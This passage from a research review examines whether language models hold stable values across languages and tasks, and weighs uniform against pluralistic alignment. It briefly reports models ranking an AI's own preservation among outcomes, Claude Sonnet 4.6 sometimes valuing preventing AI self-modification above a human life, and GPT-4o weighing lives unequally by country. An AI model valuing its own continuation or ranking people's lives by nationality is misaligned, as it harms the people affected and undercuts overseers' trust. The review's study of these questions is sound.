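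They then looked for a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Because a model's choices are never perfectly consistent, they let each outcome's utility vary around an average *μ* with a spread *σ*. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²) ),

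where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and both have a spread of 1, the fraction is 0.71 and the model should choose *x* 76% of the time. The researchers searched for the averages and spreads that best reproduced each model's choices.

A model's preferences are more coherent the better these numbers fit them. If a model prefers a kayak to a parrot, a parrot to a horse and a horse to a kayak, no set of utilities can represent its preferences. For the largest models, the probability of such a cycle was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better as models became larger, and the researchers could estimate them from the models' internal states. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60%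 of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also repeated the test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and report that the utilities correlated strongly between languages. This result is much more consistent than most of the questionnaire results, but the method may partly explain it. As in the trolley study by Jin and colleagues, the answers were averaged over both orders of the options, which makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent. The test also had no option for rating two outcomes as equally good. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country disappeared.

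### The same choices in different tasks

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) used the same approach with 50 outcomes and five models, but varied the task. Each model made the choice either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and could reason before answering. All the prompts were in English, so the experiment is relevant to differences between languages only by analogy.

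The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. That figure is high partly because each outcome was compared across ten pairs of tasks. Of all these comparisons, 21.9% were significant.

A high correlation can hide important reversals. For 50 outcomes, the rank correlation is

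*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (50 × (50² − 1)),

where *d* is the change in an outcome's rank. Suppose that preventing a death in each of seven world regions takes up seven neighbouring ranks, and that a second task reverses their order. The ranks change by 6, 4, 2, 0, 2, 4 and 6 places, the squares add up to 112, and *ρ* is still 0.995. A model could completely reverse whose lives it puts first without any visible effect on the correlation. The strong correlations between languages could hide similar reversals, because nearly everyone prefers a kayak to an asteroid strike.

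The rankings of animals, human lives and the AI's own preservation were the least stable, while major world events such as nuclear war mostly kept the same rank. In six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none in the other three settings.

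Trhlik and colleagues also report that the ratio between two outcomes' utilities typically changed by a factor of 2.47 between the most different tasks. They call these ratios exchange rates, but Mazeika and colleagues used that term for how many units of one thing a model treats as equal to another. The ratios also become very large when an outcome's utility is close to zero. The changes in rank are therefore better evidence.

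Sensitivity to wording does not seem to explain the effect of the task. In a second experiment, the models compared countries on qualities such as "better vibes" and democracy. Changing the task significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), while paraphrasing the prompt did so in 3 of 30 (10%). All five models also favoured countries in the Global South more in the video script than with no context.

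A different task may, however, change what the user is asking for. Someone writing a video script for a client picks what suits the video, whatever their own opinion. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user wants. The same problem arises with language, since an answer in Arabic may reflect a prediction of what Arabic speakers expect to hear.

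### A stable centre

Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) that models have a stable core of values but express it differently depending on the situation. They put 242 World Values Survey questions to 106 models in 625 situations, which varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy. They converted the answers into scores for the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include security, tradition and benevolence, and compared these with the scores of about 95,000 people. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other.

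The researchers write a model's expressed values as

*v* = *C*(*P*, *E*),

where *P* stands for its trained parameters, *E* for the situation and *C* for its reasoning. This formula does not show that there is only one value system. A model with one set of values in Hindi and an unrelated set in Russian would fit it equally well, with the language as part of *E*.

Their evidence for a core is that models' answers are tightly clustered. Of the 21 models they list, 11 varied less than the population of any country. But a country's variation comes from thousands of people, while a model's comes from asking the same model in many situations. One person would presumably also vary less than a whole country. As further evidence that models hold fixed positions, the researchers cite a test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often repeated the same wrong answer when predicting the emoji in a tweet, but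 this kind of consistency has little to do with values.

Some models were far less tightly clustered than others, with a spread of 0.065 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.453 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the model most affected by the task in the study by Trhlik and colleagues. Some models may therefore have more coherent values than others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used mostly English prompts and say that other languages still need testing.

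### Three readings

These results leave three possible explanations for a model giving different answers in two languages. It may have one value system and express it somewhat noisily, it may have a separate persona for each language, or it may have no stable values. The invented figures below show how often a model would agree with a statement under each explanation, with the statement worded in two independent ways in each language.

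| Reading | Language A, wording 1 | Language A, wording 2 | Language B, wording 1 | Language B, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value system with noise | 72% | 67% | 70% | 74% |
| A persona for each language | 88% | 91% | 24% | 29% |
| No stable values | 81% | 35% | 42% | 77% |

If a model has one value system, the gap between its answers in different languages should shrink as researchers average over more wordings of each question, except where a translation changes the meaning. If it has a persona for each language, the gap should remain and should also appear on related questions. For example, if it puts more weight on family duty in Hindi than in German, it should also give more family-minded advice in Hindi. Even then, its Hindi persona could have values that few Hindi speakers share.

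If a model has no stable values, the gap should depend on the wording and predict nothing else. Khan and colleagues come closest to the view that models lack stable values. They varied the format and also tested whether a model that resembled a culture on some of Hofstede's dimensions resembled it on the others. The resulting groupings were close to random. But the dimensions are only partly correlated among people too, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

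A researcher who used only the first wording in each language, as Labat and colleagues did in comparing "polyglots" and "multitudes", would find a large gap in both the second and third rows and could not tell the two apart. Labat and colleagues' results also suggest that no single reading has to hold for the whole model. The answers on equal rights look like one value system, while those on work and family could fit either of the other two readings.

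### The case for the same values in every language

One argument for uniform values is equal treatment. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and they call such results morally concerning. If this exchange rate also varied with the prompt's language, people asking the same question in different languages would get answers that weighed the same lives differently.

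They propose training a model toward the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group chosen to represent the public. They simulated one with a language model and profiles from the United States census. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the simulated assembly's votes raised its agreement with the majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on new questions. This shows that developers can train a model toward preferences they choose, but an assembly of simulated Americans would be a poor choice for users in other countries.

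Uniform values would also make models more predictable. Trhlik and colleagues warn that a safety test in one setting gives limited assurance about another. By the same reasoning, if a model's values change with the language, a developer that tests it mostly in English can't assume that the results hold in Swahili.

Others appeal to universal rights. Kelsey Piper, for example, thinks models are right to support equality between the sexes in every language. Claude's constitution draws partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Pourdavood objects that even principles meant to be universal were chosen, interpreted and weighed by people from a particular culture. He cites a 2024 experiment in which about 1,000 people contributed to a constitution for a model. The resulting model was less biased on several measures, but all the participants were American. Pourdavood wants people from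 around the world to help write such documents. This proposal would be compatible with using the same principles in every language.

### The case for local values

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue that a model tied to one outlook is less useful to people who don't share it. They object to training on average preferences because it treats disagreement between people as noise. They also see diversity as valuable in itself and cite Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls among the thinkers who defended political pluralism.

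Another concern is homogenisation. Pourdavood warns that if people in many cultures take personal advice from a model with one cultural outlook, the advice could gradually change how they think about contested moral questions. Switching to another model may not help much, because Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as the models get larger, even when different companies make them.

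*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues for pluralism on the grounds that human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them all. If so, there may be no single correct balance between, say, loyalty to parents and personal freedom for developers to apply everywhere. Incommensurability also casts doubt on utility functions as descriptions of values, because researchers who make a model choose between two outcomes obtain a trade-off whether or not the outcomes are comparable.

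### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could accommodate different values:

- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents all reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or a significant part of the population agrees with it, and developers may add restrictions for safety.
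- **Steerable pluralism.** The model answers from a specified perspective, such as a culture, a philosophy or a political view. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) puts both cultural alignment and personalisation in this category.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

These aims can conflict. If 90% of a population rejects a practice, a distributional model defends it in one reply out of ten, while an Overton model includes the minority view in every reply. An Overton model could also present the same range of views in every language.

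Current training seems to work against distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between models' answers and people's before and after preference tuning and other fine-tuning. For Llama 2 13B, the distance rose from 0.40 to 0.55 for Japan and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the United States. This fits their observation that tuned models concentrate on fewer answers. Developers can also train for pluralism directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to teach a single small model to present several perspectives.

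### A hard case

Views on homosexuality differ so widely, as the survey averages for Iran and the Netherlands show, that no single answer could match them all. The table shows how a model would respond under each kind of pluralism to the survey question and to the request for advice from Pourdavood's study, in which a father asks what to do after his son comes out as gay.

| Kind | Asked to rate homosexuality | Asked for advice by the father |
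|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains the main positions instead of giving one number | Discusses each response that counts as reasonable |
| Steerable | Gives the rating that follows from a stated perspective | Advises him according to the values he names |
| Distributional | Gives each rating as often as the population does | Tells some fathers to support their sons and others to disapprove, partly by chance |

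Supporters of uniform values would want the father to get the same recommendation in every language, because what happens to the son does not depend on the language his father writes in. But uniformity alone does not determine the recommendation, since advising every father to disapprove would be just as consistent. The case for acceptance needs a further argument, such as the son's right to equal treatment.

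Supporters of local values could reply that the father has to live with his parents and community, so advice that ignores them may be useless to him. But if the model simply adopts the majority view in his country, it may help him reject his son. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that a distributional model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and suggest limiting it to reasonable answers. In this case, people disagree about which answers are reasonable. If a view is reasonable whenever a large part of the population holds it, disapproval counts as reasonable unless the developer rules it out.

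A compromise would be to adapt how the advice is phrased but keep its substance. The model could acknowledge the grandparents' beliefs and suggest how to talk to them, while still recommending that the father support his son. Claude did something similar in Pourdavood's study, where naming a country somewhat changed how Claude framed its answers but hardly changed its position. Pourdavood regards this as a failure to adapt, but someone who wants uniform values could see it as the right result.

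Even if values should vary, the language of the prompt is a poor guide to which values a person wants. Suppose the father writes in Arabic and his bilingual son writes in English. A model that followed the majority view among each language's speakers could tell the father to disapprove and the son to expect his father's support. Bilingual users could also get a different recommendation by switching languages, even though their values had not changed.

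Following the majority also fails people who disagree with it, such as a gay man writing in Persian or a religious conservative writing in Dutch. And when several countries share a language, majority opinion can differ between them. If two such countries have equal numbers of speakers, and 20% of people accept homosexuality in one and 80% in the other, a model that matches the speakers' combined opinion expresses acceptance half the time, which is 30 percentage points away from opinion in each country.

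Steerable pluralism avoids some of these problems because users can state their own perspective, whatever their language or country. Developers must still decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as nationality can lead to stereotypes. Many users will not state a perspective, so the model also needs a default.

After finding differences between languages in Claude's conversations, Anthropic wrote that it was not yet sure "how much of this variation is desirable". Claude's constitution describes its core values but does not specify how they should vary by language. Some of the variation may suit different conversational norms, which could be a reason to keep it. Some may arise because training produces the intended behaviour more reliably in certain languages, which would leave users of other languages with a worse service. Anthropic says that deciding between these possibilities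 would mean weighing the views of the people who speak each language. Those people will not all agree, so the company would still have to choose how much weight to give a majority.
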